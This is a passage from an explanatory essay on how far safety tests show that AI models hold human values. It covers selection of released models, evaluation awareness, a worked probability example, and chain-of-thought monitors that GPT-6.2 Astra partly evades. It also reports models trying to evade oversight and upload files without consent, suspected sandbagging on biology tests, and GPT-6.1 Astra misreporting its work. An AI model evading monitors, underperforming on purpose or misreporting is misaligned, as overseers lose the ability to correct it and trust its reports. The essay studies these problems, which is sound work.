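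Developers also choose which models to release. If a company makes ten models and releases the three that do best on its safety tests, the released models will look well behaved even if its training usually fails. GPT-6.1 Astra is a publicly known example of a model that didn't pass, and others may have failed without outsiders hearing of it. The relevant figure for the weak-wiring claim is how often training produces a model that values human norms, and the record of released models probably overstates it.

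OpenAI has also disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, including attempts to evade oversight and to upload files without a user's consent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company doesn't think the industry has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

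### Models that recognise tests

All these results come from tests, and capable models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI says that this evaluation awareness limits what GPT-6 Astra's alignment results can show, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it. If a model can tell when people are watching, it is much harder to find out whether it values human norms or merely obeys them.

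Passing tests is weak evidence that a model is sincere if a pretender would recognise nearly all of them. Suppose a sincere model passes every test, while a pretender passes every test it recognises and fails one in ten of the others. A pretender that never recognises a test has a chance of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, of passing 100 in a row, so 100 passes would almost rule it out. A pretender that recognises 99 per cent of tests fails only one in 1,000 on average, and has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 100. In that case, someone who began by thinking sincerity and pretence equally likely should raise the probability of sincerity from 50 per cent to only about 52.5 per cent.

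A model that recognises a test might behave exactly as it would have anyway, but its good results no longer provide much evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

Researchers can try to get around the problem by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This has been useful because models often write down plans that their final answers conceal. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Some of the apparent improvement in the 54,000 programming tasks could therefore come from misbehaviour going undetected. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of one model's misdeeds and 40 per cent of another's, the second model will get half as many flags even if both misbehave equally often. Nothing suggests that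 the actual decline in detection was that large.

thezvi concludes that developers should expect their monitoring to have little value where it matters most, now or soon. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than it could have on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge because it sensed that they were tests. He offers this as his best guess, and the outside experts' results he bases it on disagree with one another. OpenAI's monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.

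A model has little reason to fake bad behaviour, so bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour, but it still doesn't identify a final goal. When GPT-6.1 Astra gave an inaccurate account of its work, it may have been trying to finish the task by any means. It may instead have learned that people give higher marks to reports without awkward details. Or it may have had no lasting goal, only a habit of writing the sort of report that usually follows a completed job. A model that wants high marks should become honest if it learns that an honest report of failure will earn the highest mark, while one with a fixed habit should go on as before. Researchers can test this, but a model that recognises the test may produce the result they hope for.
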